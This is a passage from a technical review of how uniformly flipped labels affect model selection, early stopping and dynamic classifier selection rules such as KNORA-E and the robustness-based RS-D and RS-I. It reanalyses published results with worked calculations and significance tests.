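Corruption can shrink the gaps between models in AUC much more than the gaps in accuracy. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives a formula in which corruption multiplies the distance of the AUC from one half by θ − θ′. Here θ is the share of true positives among the records labelled positive, and θ′ is their share among those labelled negative. If a tenth of all records are positive and the probability ρ of flipping a label is 0.2, θ is 0.31 and θ′ is 0.03, so the multiplier is only 0.28. An AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.61, and one of 0.85 becomes 0.60. Corruption also increases the number of records labelled positive, which reduces the sampling error and offsets some of this loss.

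F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does not always keep the order. Menon and colleagues say that optimising it requires the corruption rates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 records are positive. Classifier X flags 80 records, 60 of them correctly, and classifier Y flags 200, 90 of them correctly. Uniform flipping at ρ = 0.2 gives these expected results:

| Metric | X, clean | Y, clean | X, corrupted | Y, corrupted |
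|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Balanced error (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Classifier X has higher accuracy and classifier Y has lower balanced error, with or without corruption. X has the higher F1 on the clean labels, but Y does on the corrupted ones. Flipping labels raises the number of records labelled positive from 100 to 260, which favours a classifier that flags many records.

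Log loss (cross-entropy) can also reverse the order, because flipped labels raise the loss most for confident classifiers. Suppose one classifier is right on 98 per cent of records and always gives its prediction a probability of 0.99, while another is right on 90 per cent and always gives 0.8. With two classes, their log losses on clean labels are 0.10 and 0.36. At ρ = 0.2 they become 0.98 and 0.58, so an experimenter who chose by log loss would pick the less accurate classifier.

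### A validation set of 115 records

One of Lassance and De Bock's smaller datasets, on diabetes, has 768 records in two classes. The validation set is 15 per cent of these, or about 115 records, of which about 6 have wrong labels at ρ = 0.05 and about 23 at ρ = 0.2.

A one-point gap in accuracy is about one record out of 115. If the two classifiers disagree on a tenth of all records, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.9 points, almost three times the gap. With ties broken at random, the better classifier is chosen about 63 per cent of the time with clean labels and about 58 per cent of the time at ρ = 0.2. Choosing it 95 per cent of the time would require about 2,700 clean validation records, or 7,500 corrupted ones.

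The results on this dataset fit that calculation. Lassance and De Bock's three base classifiers were random forests, gradient boosting and XGBoost, another form of boosting. With clean labels, the best fixed choice was gradient boosting, with a mean test accuracy of 77.1 per cent, while choosing the single best classifier on the validation set gave 76.3. At ρ = 0.2, the best fixed choice was random forests, with 75.3 per cent, while choosing on the validation set gave 74.2. The gap was about one point in both cases, so the small size of the validation set may have mattered more than the flipped labels. The test sets are just as small, though, and a one-point difference could be chance even after averaging over 15 splits.

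The electricity dataset has 45,312 records, almost 6,800 of them for validation. The single best model had exactly the same mean accuracy as random forests at ρ = 0, 0.05 and 0.1, presumably because it was a random forest in every split. Random forests led by 2.4 points with clean labels and 1.4 points at ρ = 0.1, and a validation set of that size is large enough to detect such gaps even after they shrink.

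### Rules that trust the nearest few records

Single-best selection uses the whole validation set to choose one classifier for all cases. The dynamic selection rules in Lassance and De Bock's comparison make a new choice for each case, based on how the classifiers performed on the validation records most similar to it. Lassance and De Bock used validation accuracy to set the number of these neighbours, up to ten.

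If each label flips independently with probability ρ, the chance that at least one of ten neighbours has a wrong label is 1 − (1 − ρ)¹⁰, or 40 per cent at ρ = 0.05. A wrong label can change the choice between two classifiers only if they make different predictions for that neighbour, because otherwise the label affects both scores equally. The table shows how often flips reverse the choice when there are two classes and the better classifier was right on every neighbour on which the two disagreed.

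| ρ | At least one of ten labels wrong | Expected wrong labels | Choice reversed, one neighbour in dispute | Choice reversed, three in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 1 | 10% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 2 | 20% | 10.4% |

Good classifiers agree on most records, so a group of ten neighbours often contains only one or two on which they disagree. A single flipped label can also affect about ten decisions, because with 115 validation records and about as many test cases, each validation record is on average among the ten nearest neighbours of ten test cases.

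Flipped validation labels put neighbour-based rules at a disadvantage. Using more neighbours would help, but the added neighbours would resemble the new case less. A rule that uses the whole validation set to choose a threshold is less affected by flipped labels, though it can still depend on a few labels if only a few records lie beyond the threshold.

### Tuning and early stopping

Validation labels matter most when the candidate models differ greatly, as versions of a large neural network do over the course of training. The network first learns patterns that many records share and later memorises individual wrong labels, so its accuracy on clean labels rises and then falls. Early stopping keeps a version from before the fall, usually the one with the highest validation accuracy. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) supports this practice with a theoretical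 analysis of the two stages.

Chen and colleagues tested early stopping with noisy validation labels on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation. With 40 per cent uniform noise and ordinary cross-entropy, the network scored 74.2 per cent on clean test labels at the end of training, while the checkpoint with the highest noisy validation accuracy scored 90.1. Selecting a checkpoint this way made almost no difference to two methods designed for noisy labels. Generalised cross-entropy, a more noise-tolerant loss, scored 92.7 per cent without selection and 92.5 with it. Co-teaching, in which two networks pick examples for each other that are probably labelled correctly, scored 92.2 and 92.4. Generalised cross-entropy was 18.5 points ahead of ordinary training without selection but only 2.4 points ahead with it, so a comparison of methods under label noise can depend heavily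 on whether each method is allowed to stop early.

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing a model on a noisy validation set. For each method, they reported the best test accuracy at any point in training, the test accuracy of the version chosen on the noisy validation set, and the average over the last epochs (passes through the training data). On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes with about 10,000 for validation, ordinary training with 50 per cent uniform noise scored 93.8, 93.0 and 52.3 per cent on these measures. Choosing the model on noisy labels therefore avoided almost all the loss of accuracy from memorisation.

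Selection worked less well for some other methods. DivideMix, which treats suspect records as unlabelled, had the highest peak accuracy at this noise level, 95.3 per cent, but the version selected on noisy labels scored 90.2. Ordinary training had a lower peak than DivideMix but scored higher after selection. Selection alone caused this reversal, since the trained networks are the same in both comparisons. However, the reversal is based on three runs per method, and the selected score for DivideMix had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

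Selection failed at 90 per cent noise. With ordinary training, the selected version scored 9.7 per cent, slightly worse than guessing among nine classes. Even the best version reached only 13.4 per cent, so the noisy validation set was not the only problem. Ma and colleagues do not make clear whether 90 per cent is the share of labels that are wrong or the share redrawn from all nine classes. If it is the share that are wrong, it is just above the limit of 8/9 for nine classes, so s is slightly negative and better models have lower expected validation scores. If it is the share redrawn, s is 0.1 and better models still have higher expected scores, but the gaps are a tenth of their original size.

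Noisy validation also seems to work fairly well for choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) tested 13 ways of learning from crowdworkers' labels on 35 datasets, made by selecting labels in different ways from five collections. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them using true or noisy labels. True labels gave the best results overall, but their advantage over noisy ones was relatively small, and default settings did consistently worse. However, the ranking of several methods changed with how the settings were chosen. The label errors were real human errors, so these results do not depend on errors being uniform.

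A larger validation set makes the choice of model more reliable but leaves fewer records for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, measured the effect of holding out more data on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent uniform label noise. Ordinary training with early stopping scored 80.3 per cent when they held out 5 per cent of the data and 77.4 per cent when they held out 30 per cent. Their own method, which needs no validation set, scored 81.6 per cent. It counts how many training records change predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops when this count first reaches a low point. Corrupted validation labels would not affect such a method, so a comparison that corrupts them would favour it.

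### Four experiments that separate learning from choosing

Lassance and De Bock compared results when the training and validation labels were both clean with results when both were corrupted. The difference combines the harm to training with the harm to model selection. Corrupting only the training set, and then only the validation set, separates the two effects. The test labels stay clean in all four conditions. The accuracies below are invented.

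| Corrupted set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 90 |
| Training only | 86 |
| Validation only | 89 |
| Both | 83 |

The drop from 90 to 86 is the harm to learning when the method can still choose models on clean labels. The drop from 90 to 89 is the harm to choosing when the candidates are well trained. These drops add up to 5 points, but corrupting both sets lowers the result by 7. The other 2 points come from an interaction, because bad validation labels do more damage when the candidates also learned from bad labels, a drop of 3 points (86 to 83) instead of 1. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such interactions can be large, because memorisation makes it far more important to stop training at the right time. Bad validation labels can also do less damage after training on noisy labels, if that training makes the candidates more alike.

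The extra conditions take little extra computation because a method uses validation labels only to choose among candidates. An experimenter can train each candidate once on clean labels and once on corrupted ones, save all the versions, and make each choice twice, once with clean validation labels and once with corrupted ones. Using the same splits and the same flipped records throughout removes a source of chance variation. Corrupting only the training set may still affect some choices, however. Lassance and De Bock, for example, set the hyperparameters of their base classifiers by cross-validation on the training records. To isolate learning completely, an experimenter would have to make those choices on clean labels as well.

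Several studies have run parts of this design. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied how well classifiers recognise images unlike their training data. They corrupted only the training labels and used clean validation labels for early stopping. Chen and colleagues compared clean and noisy validation on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping images with real labelling errors. Ordinary training reached 69.0 per cent accuracy with clean validation labels and 69.1 per cent with noisy ones. Each validation set had about 14,000 images, so this result is weak evidence about sets of 115. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) made the same comparison for methods that train with extra information about the labels, such as who assigned them. Most methods did better with clean validation labels, but the main findings stayed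 the same.

Clean validation labels are often unrealistic because somebody has to check them by hand. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) says that a noisy validation set is typically the only option for this reason, and uses one for tuning. When the corruption stands in for a distribution shift, having clean validation labels also means already having labelled records from the test distribution. In the hospital example, these would be correctly labelled records from the second hospital, which could help with training.

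It may still be feasible to obtain a small number of clean labels. With two classes and ρ = 0.2, 41 hand-checked labels would be about as reliable for choosing between two classifiers as 115 corrupted validation records. Matching a larger noisy set requires more clean labels. In a test of label correction on CIFAR-10, *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) found that a noisy validation set worked about as well as 1,500 to 3,000 additional clean records, and better than the 1,000 that earlier studies had typically used.

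## Experiments with rules that pick a classifier for each case

Three studies have tested dynamic selection with randomly flipped labels, and the same rules look better in some than in others. In one, a well-known rule called KNORA-E did worse than a majority vote on most datasets once a tenth of the labels were wrong. In another, it did better than the single best classifier on about half of the datasets with a fifth of the labels wrong. The studies used different classifiers, baselines and ways of judging the classifiers, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

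### How the rules choose

Most dynamic selection rules choose from a pool of trained classifiers based on their results on the labelled records most similar to the new case. The hope is that different classifiers are good at different kinds of case. Lassance and De Bock compared their rules with four older ones, which Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018) describe in their survey *Dynamic classifier selection*.

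KNORA-E ("eliminate") keeps only the classifiers that are right on all of the k records nearest to the new case, and these vote on its label. If no classifier qualifies, the rule drops the farthest record and repeats the check. KNORA-U ("union") keeps every classifier that is right on at least one of the k records and gives it one vote for each record it gets right.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose three classifiers have these results on the five nearest records:

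| Classifier | Nearest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Prediction for the new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | right | right | right | wrong | right | ill |
| Y | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | healthy |
| Z | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | healthy |

No classifier is right on all five records or on the nearest four. Only X is right on the nearest three, so KNORA-E uses X's prediction, "ill". KNORA-U gives X four votes, Y two and Z three, so "healthy" wins five to four.

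Because there are only two classes, flipping the label of the nearest record makes X and Y wrong on it and Z right. Z is then the only classifier that is right on all four nearest records, so KNORA-E changes its answer to "healthy". KNORA-U gives three votes to X, one to Y and four to Z, and its answer stays the same.

MCB (multiple classifier behaviour) finds labelled records on which the pool's predictions resemble its predictions for the new case, then uses the classifier that is most accurate on those records. META-DES trains a further classifier to predict whether a given member of the pool will be right on a given case, using information such as that member's results on nearby records. Wrong labels can therefore introduce errors into META-DES both when it trains this further classifier and when it looks up the nearby results.

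### Choosing by robustness in remote sensing

In *Robust dynamic classifier selection for remote sensing image classification*, Li, Huang and Pižurica proposed choosing a classifier for each case by its robustness, meaning how far one can alter the classifier without changing its prediction. Li and colleagues' 2020 study tested this idea with wrong labels.

Their pool consisted of naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate probabilities by counting training records. To measure how robust a prediction is, they in effect add imaginary data to the counts. The prediction's threshold is the largest amount that leaves it unchanged, however the data is distributed. On the Salinas farmland image, fewer predictions had high thresholds as ρ rose.

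They proposed three rules:

- R-T uses the classifier with the highest threshold for the new case.
- R-LA makes a separate list for each classifier, containing the training records whose thresholds are closest to that of the new case. It picks the classifier that is right most often on its own list.
- R-EU makes one list for all classifiers, containing the records that are closest to the new case on all thresholds together. It picks the classifier that is right most often on this list.

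R-LA and R-EU still use neighbours, but these are records on which the classifiers were about as robust as on the new case. The records' features may be quite different from those of the new case.

The experiments covered the Salinas image, HYDICE Urban and GRSS2013. On the first two, the rules chose between a classifier that used each pixel's spectrum and one that used the spatial patterns around it. GRSS2013 added a third classifier that used height. Li and colleagues trained on a tenth of the labelled pixels, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random draws. They raised ρ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and flipped only training labels.

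On the first two images, all three rules were more accurate than the classifiers they chose between, at every level of corruption. R-EU tended to be the best of the three at low and moderate levels, and R-T or R-LA at the highest. On GRSS2013, R-EU was the most accurate method at every level.

On GRSS2013, not all the rules outperformed the classifiers they select from, although Li and colleagues conclude that they do. R-T was less accurate than the spatial classifier alone at every noise level, by 12 percentage points even with clean labels. R-LA was less accurate than the spatial classifier from ρ = 0.3 upwards. As Li and colleagues point out, R-T's weakness is that the relation between threshold and accuracy differs from one classifier to another. A weak classifier can therefore have high thresholds and still be wrong.

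The study also compared the rules with other kinds of classifier. Support vector machines lost far more accuracy as ρ rose, but this comparison partly reflects a difference in features, because they used only the spectra. A graph-based method that used all the features also lost much more accuracy than R-EU. The results support choosing a classifier by robustness over using a single naive Bayes classifier. Li and colleagues did not include KNORA or any other established selection rule, so the study does not compare choosing by robustness with choosing by similar features.

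### A pool of 100 simple classifiers

Walmsley (2020), in *An Investigation into the Effects of Label Noise on Dynamic Selection Algorithms*, tested the established rules on a larger scale, using 64 two-class datasets with unequal class sizes. The pool for each dataset contained 100 perceptrons, simple classifiers that draw a straight boundary between the classes. Each perceptron learned from its own random sample of the training records, drawn with replacement.

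Walmsley flipped each training label with a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, then used the same corrupted training set to judge the classifiers on the seven records nearest each case. Performance was measured by AUC. The baseline was a static ensemble, which took a majority vote of all 100 perceptrons on every case. *An investigation into the effects of label noise on Dynamic Selection algorithms* (Walmsley, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) is a later journal version of the study.

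Besides the two KNORA rules, Walmsley tested OLA and LCA. OLA uses the classifier that predicts the most neighbours correctly. LCA counts a neighbour only if the classifier puts both it and the new case in the same class. The table shows the number of datasets on which each rule won, tied and lost against the static ensemble.

| Noise level | KNORA-U | KNORA-E | OLA | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26–29–9 | 32–9–23 | 32–4–28 | 18–4–42 |
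| 0.1 | 48–5–11 | 22–0–42 | 36–0–28 | 12–0–52 |
| 0.2 | 48–1–15 | 18–0–46 | 23–0–41 | 7–0–57 |
| 0.3 | 44–1–19 | 13–0–51 | 18–0–46 | 7–0–57 |
| 0.4 | 30–0–34 | 7–0–57 | 13–0–51 | 5–0–59 |

Walmsley compared each rule with the static ensemble using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for both the size and direction of the differences. With clean labels, all the rules except LCA were significantly better than the static ensemble. At a noise level of 0.1, only KNORA-U among those four was still significantly better. It remained so at 0.2 and 0.3 (p < 0.001 for both), but not at 0.4 (p = 0.40).

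Walmsley calls a noise level of 0.4 extreme. With two classes, s is only 0.2 at that level, so a learner needs about 25 times as many records as with clean labels. KNORA-U still had a slightly better average rank than the static ensemble, although it lost on more datasets than it won. Walmsley takes this as a sign that the static ensemble does very badly when it fails.

KNORA-U withstands noise because it rejects so few classifiers. A good classifier stays in the vote unless it is wrong on all seven neighbours, and one flipped label removes only one of its votes. With clean labels, KNORA-U tied with the static ensemble on 29 datasets, as one would expect from a rule that keeps nearly every classifier. Its 48 wins at a noise level of 0.1 suggest that the extra votes for locally accurate classifiers are still useful.

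KNORA-E is at the other extreme. The nearest record is the last one it drops, so if that record's label has flipped, every classifier that predicts its true class fails at every neighbourhood size. In a pool of 100 perceptrons, some usually misclassify the record, and these then decide the new case. At a noise level of 0.1, this can happen in a tenth of all cases. LCA is also fragile, because it may judge a classifier on only two or three of the seven neighbours, so each flipped label has a large effect.

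Another of Walmsley's experiments helps to separate the harm that noise does to choosing classifiers from the harm it does to training them. Walmsley kept the same 100 perceptrons and changed only the records used to judge them, drawing 10 or 50 random samples in which a record was less likely to appear if most of its neighbours had a different label. The selection rule ran on each sample, and a majority vote combined the results. At a noise level of 0.1 with 10 samples, KNORA-E now beat the static ensemble on 42 datasets and lost on 20. When all records were equally likely to be sampled, it won on only 26 and lost on 38, so averaging over samples cannot explain the improvement.

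The classifiers were the same throughout, so KNORA-E's losses at a noise level of 0.1 came mainly from choosing badly among them. The repair stopped working at higher noise levels. KNORA-E won on 30 datasets and lost on 34 at 0.2, and won on 23 and lost on 41 at 0.3. When many labels are wrong, a record's neighbours are a poor guide to whether its own label is right.

Fire-DES++, a stricter way of cleaning the labels, did worse under noise. It removes records whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, then discards classifiers that cannot tell apart any two neighbours with different labels. With clean labels, it raised KNORA-E to 40 wins against 16 losses and gave it the best average rank in the study. At a noise level of 0.3, the combination won on 7 datasets and lost on 57. If one label flips in a region where all records belong to the same class, Fire-DES++ treats the region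 as if it contained a class boundary and may discard the classifiers that correctly assign every record there to one class.

### The robustness score of Lassance and De Bock

Lassance and De Bock wanted a measure of robustness that works for any classifier that gives class probabilities. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely class for a case, their score is

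r = (p₁ − p₂)/p₁ = 1 − p₂/p₁

A prediction whose top two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 has a score of 0.5, and one with 0.9 and 0.05 has a score of 0.94. The score is 0 when the top two classes are equally likely and 1 when the top class has probability 1.

The formula comes from asking how wrong the model could be before its prediction changes. The prediction changes only if another distribution raises the probability of the second class relative to the first by a factor of at least p₁/p₂. Lassance and De Bock compare two distributions by taking the ratio of their probabilities for every combination of features and label, then dividing the largest ratio by the smallest. They prove that if the result is below p₁/p₂, both distributions give the same prediction. A robust model's prediction therefore matches that of the true distribution as long as the two are close enough by this measure.

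This guarantee is of little use for flipped labels. If the features rule out a class for some records, flipping gives that class a positive probability for those records. The smallest ratio of the clean to the corrupted distribution is then zero, the distance is at its maximum, and the guarantee covers no predictions. The guarantee has to hold for the worst shift of a given size, but uniform flipping is one of the mildest, since below the limit on ρ it leaves the best prediction unchanged for every record.

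Lassance and De Bock therefore also tested the score directly, on uncorrupted data. When they removed test cases, starting with the lowest scores, accuracy on the remaining cases rose. The score worked better than an earlier robustness measure designed for one type of forest. They warn that their score can favour overconfident models and recommend calibrating models first, which means adjusting a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. They describe no calibration step in their experiments on dynamic selection.

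Their two selection rules use only the two models with the highest validation accuracy. Call the better one M1 and the other M2. For each case, the rules divide the robustness of M2's prediction by that of M1's. They use M2 if the quotient is above a threshold t and M1 otherwise. The rules differ in how they set t:

- RS-D takes the direct approach and chooses the t that gives the combination the highest accuracy on the validation set.
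- RS-I looks only at the validation records above t, and chooses the t at which M2's lead in accuracy over M1 on those records is largest.

A large lead is easiest to find in a small group of records, so RS-I probably switches away from M1 less often than RS-D does. Its results would therefore stay close to those of the single best classifier.

### Wins over the single best

For each method, Lassance and De Bock counted how many of their 15 datasets it classified with a higher mean accuracy than the single best classifier. The pool contained gradient boosting, random forest and XGBoost. Always using a random forest is included here for comparison.

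| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| KNORA-U | 10 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| KNORA-E | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| META-DES | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| RS-D | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| RS-I | 11 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Always random forest | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

(These are the published counts. The mean accuracies behind them give KNORA-E 8 wins at ρ = 0.2, not 9.)

At ρ = 0.05, RS-D and RS-I beat the single best classifier on most datasets, but none of the four older rules did. Lassance and De Bock describe RS-I as the more reliable of the two and RS-D as more likely to give the best result, and say this behaviour "remains consistent" at higher levels. The results in the table fit that description at 0.1, but at 0.2 KNORA-U, KNORA-E and META-DES again beat the single best classifier on most datasets, and RS-I no longer has more wins than RS-D.

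A rule may win more often under corruption partly because the baseline, the single best classifier, gets worse. That classifier is chosen using corrupted validation labels, and always using a random forest instead would have beaten it on 8 of the 15 datasets under corruption.

A direct comparison between two rules avoids this problem. RS-D had a higher mean accuracy than KNORA-E on 10 datasets with clean labels, 12 at ρ = 0.05, 13 at 0.1 and 10 at 0.2. It was ahead at every level, but on no more datasets at the highest level than with clean labels.

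Lassance and De Bock suggest that the older rules are unstable because they search the whole feature space for neighbours, whereas robustness reduces each case to a few numbers. That fits the earlier calculations about small neighbourhoods. But some of the older rules' largest losses came from using weaker models when one model was clearly better. On the vowel dataset with clean labels, random forest scored 95.6 per cent, XGBoost 90.0 and gradient boosting 86.8, so using either of the weaker models was nearly always a mistake. KNORA-E scored 92.8 per cent there, RS-D 94.2 and RS-I 95.2. Lassance and De Bock propose testing whether one model is clearly better than the others, and preferring RS-I if it is.

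### How small the margins are

A count of wins doesn't show their size, and nine of RS-I's twelve wins at ρ = 0.05 are by less than 0.1 percentage point. Four of them, on the datasets authent, diabetes, segment and texture, are by a single test prediction. On diabetes, RS-I got 1,325 of the 1,740 predictions across the 15 test sets right, and the single best classifier got 1,324.

The next table gives the mean difference from the single best over all 15 datasets, in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

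| Rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNORA-E | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| RS-D | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.25 |
| RS-I | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.09 |

RS-D gains more than RS-I at every corrupted level, although it has fewer wins at two of them. Its advantage over the single best also grows with ρ. KNORA-E's negative means are due in large part to the vowel dataset, where it lost by about 3 points at ρ = 0.2. Without vowel, its mean at that level would be +0.06.

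A sign test gives the probability of a record at least this uneven if each rule were equally likely to win or lose on every dataset. At ρ = 0.05, RS-I won on twelve datasets, lost on two and tied on the robot dataset. Sign tests usually leave out ties, which gives twelve wins out of fourteen and a two-sided p-value of 0.013. Counting the tie as a loss gives twelve out of fifteen and a p-value of 0.035, the same as at ρ = 0.1, where there were no ties.

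RS-I therefore passes the conventional 5 per cent threshold at those two levels, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Lassance and De Bock compared six rules, and multiplying the smaller p-value by six to allow for this gives 0.08. The test also treats the datasets as independent, although two of them are versions of the same artificial waveform problem, and it counts a win by one prediction the same as a win by fifty. At ρ = 0.2, eleven wins and four losses give a p-value of 0.12.

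### A sudden drop in one of the base models

Random forest gave strange results on the texture dataset. Its mean accuracy was 97.5 per cent with clean labels, 87.3 at ρ = 0.05, 86.8 at 0.1 and 86.5 at 0.2. Accuracy fell by about ten points with the first 5 per cent of wrong labels, and by less than one point with the next 15 per cent. XGBoost's accuracy did not fall on the same data at ρ = 0.05.

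If the wrong labels themselves were reducing the forest's accuracy, it should have kept falling as ρ rose. A single drop suggests that the forest's settings changed as soon as there was any corruption. Two other datasets show the same pattern. As ρ rose, random forest's accuracy went from 97.4 per cent to 91.9, 92.1 and 92.0 on segment, and from 99.3 to 96.8, 96.8 and 96.4 on robot.

This is an inference that the published averages cannot confirm. It also does not explain why cross-validation would have chosen the worse settings. Lassance and De Bock cross-validated on the corrupted training set, but at ρ = 0.05 a ten-point gap in accuracy would still be at least nine points on corrupted labels, so cross-validated accuracy should have revealed it. They might have used a criterion that penalizes confident predictions, such as log loss, or tried a different list of settings. Publishing the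 chosen settings for each split would show whether the inference is right.

Whatever the cause, the step changes the selection rules' task. With clean labels, the three models on texture were within 0.6 points of one another. At ρ = 0.05, random forest was almost 11 points behind XGBoost, so the rules were choosing from a pool with one poor model rather than from three good models with unreliable labels. This puts rules that let every model vote at a disadvantage.

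### What flipping does to the robustness score

Uniform flipping may also suit the robustness score better than other shifts would. Suppose there are two classes and a model learns the corrupted probabilities perfectly. Its top probability then changes from p₁ to (1 − 2ρ)p₁ + ρ, and a little algebra gives the new score in terms of the old one:

new r = (1 − 2ρ)r/(1 − ρr)

The new score is lower than the old one unless r is 0, and at ρ = 0.2 it cannot exceed 0.75. It always rises with the old score, so corruption compresses the scores but keeps the model's cases in the same order from most to least robust. For example, cases with top probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6 have scores of 0.99, 0.89 and 0.33 before corruption and 0.74, 0.65 and 0.21 after it.

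A score that relies on this order therefore keeps its meaning under uniform flips, whereas a single flipped label can change the choice made by a neighbour-based rule. Other shifts need not preserve this order. A model from one hospital could assign high confidence to its predictions for an unfamiliar kind of patient in another and be wrong about most of them. If so, success with flipped labels would overstate how useful the score is under shifts in general.

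The argument has limits because RS-D and RS-I use the ratio of two models' scores, not the scores of one model, and flipping labels can change the order of those ratios. Suppose M1 gives its top class a probability of 0.80 in case A and 0.60 in case B, while M2 gives 0.95 and 0.635. The ratio is 1.26 in A and 1.28 in B. If both models learn from labels corrupted at ρ = 0.2, the ratios become 1.32 and 1.30. This reverses the order of A and B, so a threshold between the two ratios would put each case on the opposite side.

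That change is small, and the rules set t after the corruption, so it may do little harm. A difference in how the two models respond to wrong labels could do more harm. If M1 learns the compressed probabilities while M2 memorises labels and remains overconfident, the quotient rises in favour of M2 as M2 becomes less reliable. The validation set can only partly correct this, because a higher threshold applies to every case.

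With three or more classes, even the order of cases by robustness within one model can change. For example, a case with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 has a score of 0.50, and a case with 0.66, 0.34 and 0 has a score of 0.48. At ρ = 0.2, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 for the first case and 0.562, 0.338 and 0.1 for the second. The scores are then 0.39 and 0.40, so the second case is now more robust. Flipping adds the same amount to every class probability, and this changes the score more when the top two are small.

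### Why KNORA-E fared differently in 2020 and 2026

Walmsley's results suggest that KNORA-E is unusable with noisy labels, while in Lassance and De Bock's experiments its performance relative to its baseline was about the same at ρ = 0.2 as with clean labels. Four differences between the studies could explain the disagreement, and neither study varied them one at a time.

The composition of the pool probably matters. When a label flips, KNORA-E favours the classifiers that got the true label wrong. If each classifier is right nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all the members of a pool of three are right about a given record 73 per cent of the time, but all the members of a pool of 100 almost never are. When all three models are right, a flipped label disqualifies all of them, and KNORA-E drops that record or falls back on a default such as a vote of the whole pool. A flipped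 label is thus more likely to leave a pool of three accurate models intact than to give the decision to its worst members. Perceptrons trained on overlapping samples are not independent, but Walmsley's large pools still had many more chances to contain a classifier with the wrong answer.

The baselines also respond differently to wrong labels. A static vote of 100 perceptrons uses no labels after training, so errors in the selection data cannot harm it. The single best model is chosen using the corrupted validation set and gets worse along with the rules it is compared with. Lassance and De Bock did not report a majority vote of their three models, the closest equivalent to Walmsley's baseline. Such a vote might have done well, because models trained on noisy labels make some different mistakes, which a vote can cancel out. At ρ = 0.2, KNORA-E was more accurate than any of the three base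 models on six datasets, compared with three when the labels were clean. Those wins at ρ = 0.2 may be due as much to voting as to good selection.

Walmsley judged the classifiers on the corrupted training set. Each perceptron had trained on about 63 per cent of those records, so fitting a flipped label could raise its score. Lassance and De Bock used a separate validation set with its own flipped labels, so fitting a flipped label in the training data would not raise a classifier's score in the same way. They also tuned the number of neighbours, up to ten, while Walmsley always used seven.

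Walmsley also used a different measure of success, AUC, on datasets with unequal classes. If 5 per cent of records belong to the rare class, only about a third of the records labelled rare at ρ = 0.1 really are, so most neighbours with that label are misleading. AUC gives the rare class as much weight as the common one, while accuracy gives it little.

An experimenter could find out which difference matters most by running KNORA-E on Lassance and De Bock's datasets with both pools and both baselines, and corrupting the training and validation labels separately. The easiest first step would be to add the majority vote of their three models, which needs no new training.

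## Uniform flips compared with the mistakes people and models make

Random flips resemble labelling mistakes more directly than they resemble a new hospital or a new camera, so if they imitate those mistakes poorly, that would be a bad sign for using them as a stand-in for other shifts. Several groups have kept the share of wrong labels the same and changed only which records get them. Random flips did less harm than realistic mistakes in some two-class tasks and more harm in tasks with many similar classes. The methods also often ranked differently under the two kinds of error.

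### The same number of errors in two places

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to label as ill or healthy. The answer is clear for 850. The other 150 are borderline and look alike, but 120 come from ill patients and 30 from healthy ones. The best prediction for a borderline scan is "ill", which is wrong for 30 of the 150.

Uniform flipping at ρ = 0.1 makes 100 labels wrong, about 15 of them on borderline scans. On average, 12 ill patients in that group are labeled "healthy" and 3 healthy patients are labeled "ill". This leaves 111 "ill" labels and 39 "healthy" ones, so the best prediction for a borderline scan is still "ill".

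Now suppose the doctors make the same number of errors, but only by missing the illness in 100 of the borderline scans. The borderline scans now have 20 "ill" labels and 130 "healthy" ones. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will call every borderline scan healthy and be wrong about 120 of the 150, so its accuracy over all the scans falls by 9 percentage points. Collecting more scans with the same kind of error does not help. Only 46 missed illnesses, less than 5 per cent of all the labels, would be enough to make "healthy" the majority label among the borderline scans.

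With many classes, realistic mistakes can also be milder than random ones. An annotator who confuses two dog breeds still gives a label that helps a classifier tell dogs from lorries, whereas a random flip may label the dog as a lorry.

### How people mislabel pictures

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowdworkers to relabel CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with three workers for each image. Using one worker's label per image gave 17 to 18 per cent wrong labels, and using the majority vote gave 9 per cent. Wei and colleagues also made a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40 per cent of its labels are wrong.

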